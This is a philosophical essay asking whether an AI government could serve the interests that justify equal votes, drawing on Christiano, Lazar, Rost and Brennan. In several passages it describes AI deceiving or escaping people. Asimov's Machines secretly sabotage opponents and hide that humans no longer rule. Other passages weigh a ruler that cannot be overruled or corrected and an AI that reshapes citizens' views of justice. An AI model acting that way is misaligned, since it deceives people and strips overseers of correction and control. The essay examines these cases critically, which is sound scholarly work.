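Lazar and Manuali argue that a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that majority voting with constitutional limits meets that standard. They say that someone who loses a vote can see that more people voted the other way, but she can't inspect how a language model reached a decision against her. The model might give a different answer if she ran it again, and she can't be sure that nobody tampered with it.

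But a transparent count shows only that no one's judgment received extra weight, not that the judgments were unbiased. In the second choice, A can see exactly how it lost, but it still gets nothing because B and C misunderstood its situation. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that seeing the count gives a persistent minority less reason to accept the outcome.

They also criticize systems that predict people's preferences from a survey and then decide for them. Repeated surveys could keep such a system up to date, but people would still miss the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with those who disagree. This matters for bias because B and C would have chosen X if they had understood what Y did to A. Under an AI government, their misunderstanding would no longer affect the law, so they would have less reason to correct it, though it would still affect what they thought of the law.

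### Whether the interest lapses

All this may be irrelevant if the interest in correcting for other people's biases applies only where other people rule. Citizens might not need votes to protect them from biased lawmakers if there were no human lawmakers, just as nobody now needs routine vaccination against smallpox because the disease is gone. They would still have the interest, as people still have an interest in not catching smallpox, but they would no longer have to do anything to secure it.

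Christiano claims that any process that denies people an equal say will set back their interests. He accepts that this depends on how the world happens to be, but he sets aside imagined worlds that lack the deep features of human life on which the claim rests. That is a fair answer to someone who imagines a society ruled by angels, but it works less well against AI government, which would have human subjects and might one day exist in this world. He could instead limit his theory to human rulers, but then it would not apply to artificial ones. Either way, dismissing remote worlds does not show that AI government would fail to serve the interest in correcting for bias.

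He has a better reply available, that human bias would remain. People would have built the system, chosen its goal and decided when to hand over power. If they could still adjust it, everyone else would be exposed to their biases without a vote to use against them. If nobody could adjust it, everyone would have to live with its initial mistakes unless it found and corrected them itself. The comparison with smallpox holds only if the makers got the system right before they gave up control, or built one that would reliably detect their mistakes.

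Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the trouble goes beyond Christiano. Theories of legitimate government generally assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and nobody has needed to state the assumption because it has always been true. Rost considers an artificial system far more capable than any human or human institution, and gives it a limited role that people can override and must periodically renew. He asks whether it could meet six requirements:

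- legitimacy
- accountability
- openness to correction and shutdown
- freedom from domination, meaning that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with others
- limits on its scope
- resilience when something fails

He finds deep failures on four of them. Better institutions might keep the system within its scope and make it more resilient, but he thinks legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new theory. The test case is harsher in one respect, because it gives people no power to override the system.

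Rost also observes that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. With a vastly more capable ruler, every safeguard would depend on people's ability to judge the ruler's performance, which they would lack. He applies this to Christiano's theory, arguing that citizens might be unable to tell whether the system was treating them as equals even if it was.

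Rost argues that standards taken from democratic theory were not bound to produce this result, because they give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, he says, largely meet the standard for accountability. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a ruler unlike any so far. Rost allows that a theory based on outcomes might be more permissive, though he doubts that people could judge the outcomes independently.

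His argument depends on a distinction between reasoning that is *opaque*, because people lack the tools to inspect it, and reasoning that is *incomprehensible*, because no human could follow it even with full access. Better tools might solve opacity. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. But an AI government would not need superhuman reasoning to be less biased than people. The accurate system in the example did better than the voters because it added up the right three numbers and gave them equal weight, which is a calculation citizens could follow.

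### Correction that people cannot check

Even so, those citizens might have no reason to believe the result. Suppose the system publishes the figures behind its second choice: A gains 5 from X and nothing from Y, while B and C gain 4 each from X and 5 each from Y. B and C can check the addition, but they still believe that A would gain something from Y, and so they still think Y is slightly better overall. To them, the system seems to have exaggerated A's loss and used the exaggeration to overrule them. They would see much the same thing if the system really were biased towards A, so most citizens would have grounds to suspect the decision in which the system improves on the vote.

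Weak publicity rules out this kind of invisible justice. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defends a related requirement for computational systems that exercise power. He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those with power over them hold it legitimately and with proper authority.

Some political theorists have applied Christiano's requirement to machine learning in courts and public agencies. They divide it into two parts. Reasons must connect a decision to the law and the facts of the case, and the people affected must be able to find out those reasons. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but they should not fine her because she drives a model of sports car that is statistically associated with speeding. Machine learning often relies on such correlations, and even experts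 may be unable to say how a system used them. These theorists still accept it within institutions that are themselves open and based on reasons, provided that officials justify the decision to introduce it and people can appeal to a body that doesn't use it. This works for an agency because citizens can ask whether its decisions serve the aims of an elected legislature. An AI government would set the aims itself, so citizens would have no independent statement of those aims against which to judge its decisions.

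Perhaps people could trust the system on its record, as patients trust doctors whose reasoning they don't follow. Rost discusses a similar theory by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its results. They can do this for a central bank with an inflation target because inflation figures are published. No published figure measures whether a government advances people's interests equally, and Rost warns that a very capable system could influence whichever measures people used instead. B and C would also judge the system's record with the same biases that led them to misjudge the law.

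Independent auditors would help. They could test the system on cases with known answers, publish its error rates for different groups and look for signs of tampering. Anyone who defends AI government as a cure for bias should insist on them. But most citizens would have to trust the auditors' findings, and if the auditors found that the system had been underestimating what C stood to lose, they could only announce it. Under the terms of the test case, neither they nor C could overrule the system, so only the system could correct the error.

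If night-shift workers suspect that a government has overlooked them, they can vote against it without first convincing anyone that they are right. This makes the vote a crude instrument, since it works just as well when their suspicion is wrong. An AI government might produce less biased laws than voters would. But a group could not make the AI reconsider if it had misjudged them, and might not be able to tell if it had treated them fairly.

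## The interest in being at home in a shared world, and whether an AI government could serve it

A government could weigh everyone's interests correctly and still make laws that many people find alien. Christiano thinks this would be a loss to them, because everyone has an interest in being at home in the world they share with others. In *The authority of democracy*, he starts from the observation that people's judgments about justice reflect the ways of life they are used to. Someone from a fishing village where families have always shared the same waters may find it obvious that nobody should own them, while someone who grew up around markets may find it just as obvious that the state should auction the fishing rights. A person can feel at home under laws that follow her own principles, but under laws that don't, she may feel like a guest even if they treat her well.

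Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, describes being at home in a shared world as having a sense of fit, connection and meaning in the larger society, not only in the associations people choose to join. Members of a small sect may feel at home in their own chapel but foreign everywhere else. An AI government could preserve their freedom to associate there, but the interest in being at home also extends to the courts, the schools and the tax system.

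### Walzer's hotel and Hegel's state

The hotel comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). Walzer imagines travellers from different cultures who meet and have to agree on principles for living together without relying on any one culture's beliefs. He compares the result to a decent hotel, which would suit anyone but be nobody's home, and he objects to philosophers who think that people with homes of their own ought to move into it. He also admits that Kafka wrote of feeling at home in hotels, and that a refugee may need one badly.

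Christiano warns that Walzer makes too much of the idea of being at home in the world. Walzer uses it to defend a society's existing moral traditions against principles invented outside them, and Christiano's own principle of equal advancement is arguably the kind Walzer distrusts. Christiano also requires that the world be egalitarian. A landowner used to deference may feel lost when his tenants become his legal equals, but this gives him no claim against them, because he misses a world in which they counted for less.

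The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought that people are free when they are at home with themselves in something other than themselves. He thought citizens of a rational state would see the family, the economy and the law as expressions of their own will rather than outside constraints. But he did not conclude that everyone should vote. In the *Philosophy of Right*, he argued that voters in large states become indifferent because a single vote has so little effect, and he preferred an assembly of deputies who spoke for organized groups such as trades. So one can think that people need to be at home in their institutions but deny that they need an equal say in them.

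### What "at home" could mean

Christiano's phrase has at least three possible readings:

- Comfort: a person feels at ease with the institutions around her and can find her way about in them.
- Fit: the laws agree with her own judgments about what is just.
- Shaping: she has helped to make the laws what they are.

In an ordinary home, people are usually comfortable, like the furniture and chose it themselves. But an immigrant may be comfortable in a country whose tax laws she thinks unjust. Someone may inherit a house furnished exactly to her taste without having chosen any of the furniture. And a couple who bought a sofa as a compromise may both dislike it, even though they chose it together.

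The furniture in Christiano's comparison stands for a person's principles, which suggests that being at home means the world fits those principles. Ten's summary adds that without freedom of conscience, people could not shape the world to suit their interests and perspectives, or develop a conception of it that makes sense to them. Comfort is the least plausible reading, because people can become comfortable in a caste system, which Christiano's egalitarian condition excludes.

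The argument for votes seems to depend on shaping, since any ruler who happened to make the right laws could provide fit. Christiano could, however, connect fit with votes through fairness. Because people in a common world share one set of laws, nobody can have laws that fit her judgments completely unless other people live with laws that fit theirs badly. Equal votes give everyone the same power to move the laws toward her own judgments. On this version of the argument, shaping matters only as a fair way to distribute the chance of fit, and it would be unnecessary if a ruler could distribute fit more fairly.

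### The outvoted citizen

Both versions face the problem that democracy leaves many people living under laws they reject. If 55 percent of voters approve a law on assisted dying, the other 45 percent may think it gravely wrong. Their votes did not stop it, and no single supporter's vote made a difference either, because the law would have passed without it.

One vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. If *n* other people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is as likely to vote yes as no, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is roughly √(2/(π*n*)). With a million other voters, that is about 1 in 1,250. But if each of them has a 51 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie falls to about one in a number with 90 digits. The chance is higher than that in real elections, because nobody knows in advance exactly how the voters lean, but it is still tiny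 when the electorate is large.

Perhaps people can take part in something without individually making a difference to it. A singer in a choir of 200 may know that the concert would have sounded the same without her, but unlike the audience, she has performed the piece. This is a reasonable defence of shaping in a large society. It works less well for the outvoted citizen, who took part in the decision but wanted a different one, and it does not defend fit.

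Christiano replies that outvoted citizens can still see that the procedure treated them as equals, which is a good reason to accept the result. But being treated as an equal is a different interest from being at home, and a fair vote can treat someone as an equal even if she finds the laws around her senseless. The reply applies to being at home only over a longer period. A person who loses on assisted dying may win on schools and get a compromise on taxes, so that over the years the laws come to reflect some of what people like her wanted.

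Permanent minorities don't have this consolation. Suppose two countries each vote on ten laws. In the first, alliances shift from law to law, and everyone wins six of the ten votes. In the second, the same 60 percent win every time. The average citizen wins six votes in both countries, but in the second, 40 percent of people live entirely under laws they opposed.

Christiano accepts that being a permanent minority sets back all three interests that support an equal say, including the interest in being at home. This can happen without tyranny. Ten explains that in what Christiano calls the pure form of the problem, the majority votes honestly for what it thinks is just, but it judges from its own perspective and the minority sees nearly everything differently. Christiano's clearest cases are indigenous peoples. Ten thinks the problem is more widespread, because religion, ethnicity and economic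 position sometimes line up so that the same people oppose one another on every issue.

As remedies, Christiano suggests partial self-government for the group or strong rights to be consulted. He also wants a minimum standard for outcomes, under which the laws must satisfy every group's interests above some threshold. Ten doubts that the minority's problem violates public equality at all, because its members vote, speak and stand for office on the same terms as everyone else, and they lose because of how interests happen to cluster. If he is right, a democracy can treat people as equals and still fail to give them a home. Such people might have reason to prefer another kind of ruler that treated them better, even if it didn't give them a home either.

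### Voting and well-being in Switzerland

Rousseau thought that the happiest people in the world were the Swiss peasants who settled affairs of state under an oak tree. Economists and political scientists have since tested a similar idea. Switzerland's 26 cantons, or member states, all have some direct democracy, but some make it easier than others for citizens to force a vote on a law, for example by requiring fewer signatures or allowing more time to collect them.

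Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton from 1 to 6 for these rights and compared the scores with a 1992 survey that asked more than 6,000 residents to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 10. The average answer was 8.2, and 29 percent gave a 10. After allowing for age, income, education, employment, citizenship and the kind of community people lived in, Frey and Stutzer found more satisfaction where citizens had stronger rights. Each extra point in a canton's score went with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share giving a 10. For comparison, being unemployed rather than employed lowered a person's chance of giving a 10 by 21.1 points.

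Frey and Stutzer suggested that referendums may keep policy closer to what voters want, or that people may value taking part whatever the policy turns out to be. To separate the two explanations, they compared Swiss citizens with resident foreigners, who lived under the same cantonal policies but generally could not vote on them. If only the policies mattered, both groups should benefit about equally. Frey and Stutzer found that citizens benefited more and concluded that much of the effect came from the right to take part.

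Foreign residents are the closest real counterpart to people who live under good laws without a say, which makes the comparison useful but imperfect. Citizens may choose policies that suit citizens better, and foreigners would then benefit less even if nobody valued taking part. Many foreigners also have a vote in another country or plan to leave, whereas the subjects of an AI government would have neither option.

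Another difficulty is that 6,000 people answered the survey, but the differences in rights came from only 26 cantons. When Frey and Stutzer allowed for unmeasured similarities among residents of the same canton, the t-value, which measures how clearly a result stands out from chance, fell from 5.08 to 3.05. The result was still statistically significant. But the German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than the French- and Italian-speaking ones, and people in different language regions may differ in how satisfied they say they are. Using newer data, Dorn and colleagues found in 2008 that no robust link remained once they controlled for language.

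Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used a 2006 survey that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with the way democracy worked. They found no substantial effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction, and very little evidence of a robust link between the two kinds of satisfaction. They did find some evidence that people were more satisfied with democracy in cantons that held frequent votes. They also cite Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who found that Americans often care more about how government reaches its decisions than about the decisions themselves, yet mostly don't want a more direct voice in making them.

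Life satisfaction at best measures comfort, since a person can enjoy her life and still think the laws unjust. The Swiss studies also compare only cantons with stronger and weaker referendum rights, all of which elect their parliaments. So the studies can't refute Christiano, but they do make it risky to defend the vote by saying it makes people happy, because the effect may not exist and an AI government might make people happy in other ways.

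### A government that serves everyone well

Suppose an AI government provides excellent service. Patients see a doctor the same day, the state writes to people in plain words and in their own language, and anyone with a problem can reach an assistant that knows the rules and can correct mistakes. The many people who feel lost in today's bureaucracies might well be more comfortable in this society than they have ever been in their own.

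This gives a person comfort, but the law on inheritance, prisons or the treatment of animals may still rest on principles she rejects, and she can't help to change them. On Christiano's view, it also wouldn't be enough for the government to satisfy every group's interests beyond the minimum threshold. Ten notes that a dictatorship could do that and still violate public equality in how it treated people's interests above the threshold.

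Isaac Asimov imagined a version of this government that nobody notices. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines plan the world economy, and war and unemployment have largely disappeared. The head of the world government learns of small failures, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal. He suspects that a group opposed to the Machines has been disobeying their instructions, and he wants to ban it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines already take disobedience into account. She says they arranged the failures so that their opponents would lose influential jobs while hardly anyone else suffered. The Machines keep this secret because people would be unhappy to learn that humans were no longer in charge.

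The people in the story are comfortable and falsely believe that they are shaping their world. Christiano could hardly accept that this feeling is enough, because he ties well-being to recognizing what is valuable, and people who are wrong about who governs them have misunderstood something basic about their own lives. If the feeling were enough, the Machines' secrecy would serve the interest perfectly and Calvin's explanation would damage it. The people's sense of being at home would also be fragile, since one honest conversation could end it.

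Calvin tells anyone who mourns the loss of control that humanity never had any, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces it did not understand. She has a point, and the Machines protect people from much that voting never did. But people who cannot prevent a failed harvest can still decide together how to share the remaining food, and under the Machines they lose that decision too. Calvin also says that only the Machines know what is best for humanity, which may be cities or a return to farming, and that they will bring it about without telling anyone. People who want to be at home in their world would presumably want to know which future the Machines have chosen.

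### Laws that match what most people think

An AI government could instead aim for laws that fit people's judgments about justice. It might regularly ask people what they think is just and pass the laws that most of them agree with. Current evidence does not establish that it could read their views accurately. Even if it could, it would give up part of its advantage in correcting for bias, because it would repeat people's mistakes about one another's interests, as when groups B and C chose law Y over X without seeing how badly Y treated A. The more often a government corrects people's judgments about justice, the less its laws will fit those judgments, unless people change their minds.

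An AI system that followed the majority on each law would also leave a permanent minority, since in the divided country the 60 percent would still get their way on all ten laws. But it could instead give the smaller group its way on four of the ten, choosing the laws that group cared about most and the larger group cared about least. The larger group could vote for the same arrangement in a democracy, but has little reason to. So if being at home means fit, members of a permanent minority might be more at home under an AI government than in the democracy they have now.

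Going further and tailoring the law to each individual would not work. A state run by AI could tailor many services, such as schooling and clinic appointments. But people's judgments about justice are mostly about how everyone should be treated. Someone who thinks factory farming is cruel can already avoid eating its products, yet she wants the farms to close, while her neighbour wants them to stay open. Even if the state gave people different criminal codes, the rule about who got which code would apply to everyone, and many people would think it unjust.

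A defender might say that people do shape the laws under a system that follows their judgments, because the laws change when enough people change their minds. This influence is real, and it may be no weaker than a vote, since one opinion among millions counts for about as much as one ballot among millions. But if people could make the system resume following their judgments whenever it stopped, they would have something very close to equal votes, and it would no longer be an AI government in the sense tested here. If they couldn't, their influence would last only as long as the system allowed it.

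This kind of dependence may not stop people from being at home. Most people are more at home in their native language than in any institution, though they never voted on its grammar. But speakers gradually change their language by using it, and they don't need permission. An AI government could refuse to let people change the law, even if it never did.

### Judgments that match the laws

The system could also make people's judgments about justice fit the laws by changing those judgments. If it wrote the laws and also ran the schools, answered people's questions and chose their news, it might lead them to see whatever it had decided as just. People would then be comfortable, and they would sincerely agree with the principles behind the laws.

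Much depends on how it changed their minds. If it showed B and C what law Y would really do to A, and they came to prefer X as a result, their judgment would have improved. The law would then fit what they thought, with no loss in the correction of bias. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), offers a way to tell this from manipulation. On his account, A wrongfully manipulates B when three things are true:

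1. A changes B's mind through a flawed process of reasoning, such as one that relies on a false premise, a hasty inference or a fear that A has stirred up.
2. A knows that this works because B does not notice the flaw or cannot correct it.
3. Without the flaw, B would go in a different direction, against A's purpose.

Christiano was writing about political campaigns and advertising, where algorithms already adapt messages to their audience. A *nudge* steers people by the way it presents a choice, without changing the options or their costs, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A *hypernudge* keeps adjusting to new data about the person, like a map application that recalculates the route after a wrong turn. *Microtargeting* sends different messages to narrow groups that are likely to respond to them. Christiano doesn't think these methods are always manipulative,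 and he doubts that they are much more opaque than ordinary advertising. They are distinctive for their precision, their speed and the amount of data they use. Small effects also add up, since a message that changes one mind in a thousand will change 10,000 in a country of 10 million.

Christiano thinks a nudge is usually not wrongful if it leads people to what they would have chosen with more time and a clearer head. A defender of AI government could therefore say that the system would only bring people to conclusions they would have reached on reflection. But Christiano allows some well-meant manipulation only when people would otherwise act irrationally or imprudently, not when they act for moral reasons. Judgments about justice are moral, so the exception doesn't seem to cover them.

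He also thinks that each person has an interest in coming to her own understanding of what to believe and do, and that manipulation sacrifices this interest to someone else's purposes. This helps explain why a perfect match between laws and citizens' judgments would be worth so little here. The match would satisfy comfort and, taken literally, fit. But it would not satisfy shaping, because the government would have shaped the citizens, who would have had no part in shaping it.

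Every society influences its members' sense of justice, and so do elected governments. Ten points out that a government could control what people believe so thoroughly between elections that it would be unlikely to lose a free vote. The same objection applies to such a government. People in a working democracy have some protection because the parties, newspapers, churches and unions that try to influence them disagree with one another.

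An AI government could weaken this protection even if it never misled anyone. Christiano argues that people look for information only while it is worth the effort, and that they depend heavily on what they pick up without trying at school, at work and in conversation. In his simplified model, employers have to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they learn more from one another, while employees who just follow orders learn little and are easier to manipulate. Under an AI government, hardly anyone would need to know how to change the law, so nearly everyone would be in the employees' position. Parties and unions would have much less to campaign for, and so less reason to inform people.

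Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that the objection to manipulation by AI is stronger when it concerns the structure of a society than a single exchange between a system and a person. Their point applies to an AI government. Even if everything it told people was accurate, those who learned nearly all they knew about the law from the AI that made it would have trouble telling whether they agreed with the law for good reasons.

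## The interest in being recognized as an equal

Christiano's third interest is in being recognized as an equal. He thinks each person has an interest in having her fellow citizens recognize and affirm her equal *moral standing*, which concerns her judgment as well as her interests. Someone can feel at home without this recognition. An old butler may know the routines of the house where he works, approve of its rules and have probably shaped a few of them, yet nobody at the dinner table regards him as an equal. A citizen's neighbours might privately believe that she is their equal and still run the country without her, so she also has an interest in their affirming her equality where she and everyone else can see it.

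### Esteem, kindness and competence

This interest is different from an interest in self-esteem. Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the British campaign for women's votes, could not vote for most of her life. She did not have a low opinion of herself, but she lacked recognition that other people owed her. In *Politics Is Not a Poem* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan quotes the political theorist Pablo Gilabert, who calls unequal political rights an affront to a person's dignity whether or not she takes offence. If Gilabert is right, a survey of how disenfranchised people feel could not show whether anyone had wronged them.

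Being treated well isn't enough to be recognized as an equal either. A champion racehorse gets better medical care than many people do. A nephew might give his elderly aunt everything she needs by paying her bills, hiring good nurses and moving her to a sunnier house, but if he never asks what she wants, he is not treating her as an equal.

Recognizing one another as equals also does not require people to think one another equally competent, which would be an impossible demand. Suppose two sisters must decide about their father's care, and one is a nurse. She may be sure she understands his illness better, and her sister may agree. It would still be wrong for her to move him into a home without asking her sister.

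### From biased judgment to disrespect

Christiano's argument from this interest to an equal say has roughly six steps:

1. Everyone's judgment about justice is fallible and tilted towards their own interests.
2. So each person has interests in having her own judgment count when her society makes law, both to correct for other people's bias and to be at home there.
3. Anyone who thinks about it can know this, including the people in power.
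4. So people who exclude someone's judgment, or give it less weight than their own, knowingly set back her interests.
5. To do that to a normal adult is to treat her like a child or a madman, and to imply that her interests matter less than other people's.
6. Each person has a fundamental interest in not receiving such treatment in public.

The argument assumes that people's judgment is biased. If people could judge impartially, a ruling group might exclude others without slighting them, just as a referee does not slight the players by making decisions without them. The interest in recognition therefore depends partly on Christiano's other two interests. If a person gained nothing from having her judgment count, it would be less clear why ignoring it would slight her.

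Most of the controversy is about the fifth step, which charges both that a person's judgment is dismissed and that her interests are ranked lower. Treating an adult like a child or a madman dismisses her judgment, but it need not rank her interests lower. Parents overrule a toddler about bedtime because they care about his interests. Christiano joins the two charges in a passage of *The Constitution of Equality* about people who disobey democratic laws they disagree with. If I disobey such a law, he writes, I am in effect "treating myself like a god or the others like children", and by putting my own judgment first I also express the superiority of my interests. Brennan quotes the passage in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), also on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, and points out that by the same reasoning, taking away people's votes would express even greater contempt.

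### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill thought a society could rank people's judgment without insulting them. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a doctor, lawyer or clergyman. In a town of 1,000 unskilled labourers and 200 professionals with five votes each, the professionals would have half the votes despite being only a sixth of the voters. Mill wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that extra votes should never let the educated outvote everybody else. He accepted that a person with no vote at all has a right to feel insulted, but thought only a fool would take offence because other people's opinions carried more weight than his.

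Estlund uses Mill's proposal against Christiano. He argues that unequal votes would convey unequal concern for people's interests only if the public believed that such concern was the reason for them. If a law gives graduates extra votes because they supposedly judge better, nobody has to conclude that graduates' interests matter more. The lawmakers may be trying to advance everyone's interests equally and think that graduates know best how to do it. Even if they are wrong about graduates, they could still fully accept Christiano's principle of equal advancement.

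Britain had both kinds of reason for the plural voting it kept until 1948. Graduates could vote for a university seat in Parliament as well as where they lived, and people with business premises in another constituency could vote there too. An extra vote for having a shop looks like extra weight for the shopkeeper's interests, whereas one for having a degree looks more like a favorable judgment of the graduate's mind. A citizen with one vote therefore could not tell what others thought of her just from the number of votes they had.

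### When people dispute who the experts are

Christiano replies that any choice of experts would be highly controversial. As Estlund reports the reply, some citizens would not unreasonably deny that the supposed experts would honour their interests equally, and so would have reason to doubt that the scheme treated everyone as equals.

In *Why Not a Philosopher King and Other Objections to Epistocracy*, Kuljanin (2019) shows how hard it would be to settle the dispute. Brennan suggests that citizens could choose the criteria for a good voter democratically, since they know well enough what makes a good doctor. Kuljanin answers that a patient who wants her doctor to know medicine still can't test whether he does. Someone who knows more than the experts would have to write the test, and someone who knows even more would have to choose who writes it. This process either never ends or ends with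 a single person whom nobody else knows enough to choose.

Estlund also thinks that the choice would be controversial, but he doubts that this is enough for Christiano's argument, because people can doubt that the experts will succeed without accusing them of bias. If the experts were all white men, he says, the claim to equal regard would be unconvincing. He is less sure that college graduates differ from other people in ways that justify suspecting them of favoring themselves. Estlund's own case against extra votes, which includes the demographic objection, doesn't require that suspicion.

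Christiano's account of bias gives him a partial answer. A cleaner who doubts that graduates will get transport policy right can also say how they will probably get it wrong, by improving the commuter trains and forgetting the night bus. Her doubt about their success is then also a suspicion of bias. But the bias is unintended, so to show that the lawmakers cared less about cleaners, she would have to show that they knew about it and went ahead anyway.

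Unequal votes might still be excusable if they benefit everyone. Suppose equal votes would give graduates and non-graduates 50 units of well-being each, while extra votes for graduates would give graduates 60 and everyone else 55. The scheme favours graduates, but a lawmaker could sincerely adopt it for the sake of the others, who gain 5. Christiano would object that nobody in a real society can produce such figures in a form that both sides accept, so the cleaner would have to rely on the graduates' estimate of what non-graduates gain.

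She has historical grounds for suspicion. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests, which were officially a measure of competence, to keep Black citizens from voting. In his 2017 review of Brennan's *Against Democracy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christiano adds the example of nineteenth-century European states, where the propertied classes held power and claimed to act for the good of all, while the states violently suppressed workers' rights. He admits that the comparison with modern democracies is unclear because the earlier societies were less developed. Still, by Estlund's own test it matters what the public believes about the reason for unequal votes, and people with such a history might well believe the worst. This supports Christiano's argument only in societies where people have cause for suspicion, but the argument was supposed to hold more widely.

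### Surgeons, plumbers and red scarves

Brennan asks why anyone should feel insulted by the claim that other people judge better. He thinks his brother-in-law, a surgeon, has better medical judgment than he does and his plumber knows more about pipes, but he doesn't think this makes either of them a better person than he is. He sees politics the same way. He says that, as a professor who teaches political economy, he would feel like a fraud if he didn't think he understood it better than many of his fellow citizens. He adds that his five-year-old son is ahead of the average American on many economic questions, because the boy is only ignorant about economics while the average American is mistaken about it. This is a clear example of the comparison between adults and children that Christiano describes, though Brennan would say the comparison is accurate.

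Brennan grants that people should often keep such beliefs to themselves. A surgeon who went round a shop telling the customers that his medical judgment was superior would be insufferable. But if a customer starts choking, the surgeon should announce that he is a doctor and take over. Brennan imagines a bystander, Bob, who has no medical training but demands a coin toss to decide who helps, on the grounds that he and the surgeon are equals. Brennan thinks that if democracy causes more unjust wars and poverty than rule by the informed, voters who take offence at losing power are behaving like Bob.

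This comparison is flawed because Bob isn't the one choking. He loses only the chance to help, whereas a citizen without a vote has to live under laws that others make. The case would be closer to politics if the surgeon were deciding on treatment for everyone in the shop, including himself and Bob, and they disagreed about what was wrong with them.

Brennan also argues that people could stop attaching so much meaning to the vote. In *The Expressive Meaning of Democracy*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he imagines a world in which every government gives its citizens a red scarf at 18 as a mark of full membership. If one government gave scarves to everybody except gay people, they would have good reason to protest. But human dignity has no deep connection with scarves, and if red dye turned out to be poisonous, people ought to find another mark. He also gives a real example. According to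 Brennan, the Fore people of Papua New Guinea showed respect for their dead by eating them, but replaced the custom once they discovered that it spread kuru, a fatal disease. He thinks that people could likewise learn to see the vote as no more significant than a plumbing licence.

He used to think otherwise, and in an earlier book he called the right to vote a metaphorical badge of equality. Now he finds it contemptible that people connect dignity with power at all. Many countries, he says, denied women and ethnic minorities the vote to mark them as inferior, and might not have done so if people had not treated the vote as a sign of status.

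This leaves Christiano and others with a dilemma. If the vote expresses equality only by convention, Brennan says, people should judge the convention by its results and change it if it does harm. If the connection is essential, someone has to prove it, and even then better government might matter more than expressing the right attitude.

### What a vote does for its owner

Christiano's review argues that a vote is more than a sign, and that its expressive value "piggy-backs on instrumental value". Political power helps people advance their interests, so depriving someone of it expresses the idea that her interests matter little or not at all. A scarf with a social meaning does little else for its owner, but a vote has a practical use, like a seat in a lifeboat. If a crew gave seats to everyone except the cooks, the cooks could tell how little the others valued them without any convention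 about what seats mean.

This offers a way out of the dilemma. The meaning of the vote may depend on facts about bias and power. Those facts could perhaps have been different, but people can't change them by agreeing to think about voting differently.

A single vote has very little effect, however, so a citizen's interests would hardly suffer if officials struck her alone off the register for life. Most people would still think that the officials had insulted her. Brennan could take this as a sign that the insult comes from convention after all. Christiano's reply works better for groups, because night-shift workers who all lose their votes also lose much of their protection against neglect. The lone citizen's complaint seems to be that the officials singled her out without a good reason, which doesn't depend on how much her vote could do for her.

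Christiano asks what the expressive value adds if it depends on the instrumental value. Perhaps people should judge a government only by how well it advances everyone's interests and ignore what it symbolizes. He answers with his argument for public equality, which is that citizens disagree too much to tell whether policies treat them as equals, but they can see whether they have equal power.

Brennan objects that "to see" is a success verb, so people can't see justice done unless it is done. If epistocracy produced more just laws, he argues, democracy would at best give citizens the mistaken belief that they were seeing justice. But Christiano means the equal distribution of power, which does exist in a well-run democracy. The objection would be a serious problem if he meant the justice of the laws. To apply it to equal power, Brennan has to add that equal power is no part of justice, which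 Christiano denies.

In *NDPR Discussion of Against Democracy* (2017), a post about the review on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan writes that Christiano doesn't seem to criticize his case against the intrinsic justice of democracy. That is not quite fair, because Christiano's remarks on expressive value do criticize it briefly. Brennan's stronger point is that even if voters' ignorance does little harm, people should still feel free to choose another system if it turns out to work better. Christiano's evidence that democracies have done well does not answer this point, so he has to rely on weak publicity instead.

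His review also points out that poorer citizens tend to know less about politics, so a rule against uninformed voters would take power from people who already have less of it. Christiano would prefer institutions that help them become informed, as unions once did for many workers. Kuljanin similarly suggests better schools and stronger public broadcasting, and cites a comparison by Curran and colleagues of public knowledge in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Finland. Finland and Denmark scored best and also had the smallest differences in knowledge between social groups. If a government could teach people what they need to know but takes away their votes instead, it is harder to believe that doubts about their judgment are the only reason.

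### Flags, statues and equal rights

A society might also affirm people's equality in ways unrelated to voting. Brennan suggests an equality sign on the flag, statues of equality in port cities, or a national day on which schoolchildren talk about it. Kuljanin summarizes the case for epistocracy as including the claim that equal political rights may signal moral equality and support people's self-respect, but that other means could do both. He accepts this claim for the sake of argument and attacks epistocracy on different grounds. He also cites *Democracy and Equality* (2007), by the philosopher Steven Wall, for the view that equal political rights are not among the basic rights that only other basic rights can limit. Wall argues that the ideal of political equality cannot by itself justify democracy, but he doesn't defend epistocracy.

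Statues are weak evidence of respect, because people in power give up almost nothing by putting them up. Equal health care, or courts that treat a minister and a street sweeper alike, would be much better evidence, because they would show that the sweeper's interests count. But moral standing also includes having one's judgment taken seriously, and equal treatment of this kind wouldn't show that, since a hospital can give excellent care to a man whose opinions everyone ignores.

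In a reply to Brennan, González-Ricoy and Queralt argue that political liberties are constitutive of social equality. If so, other honours can't make up for their absence. If an aristocracy put up a statue of equality in its main square, the nobles would still make the laws and the commoners would still have to obey them. Brennan could reply that this inequality matters no more than the one between a plumber and his customer, but the customer can dismiss the plumber, which the commoners can't do to the nobles.

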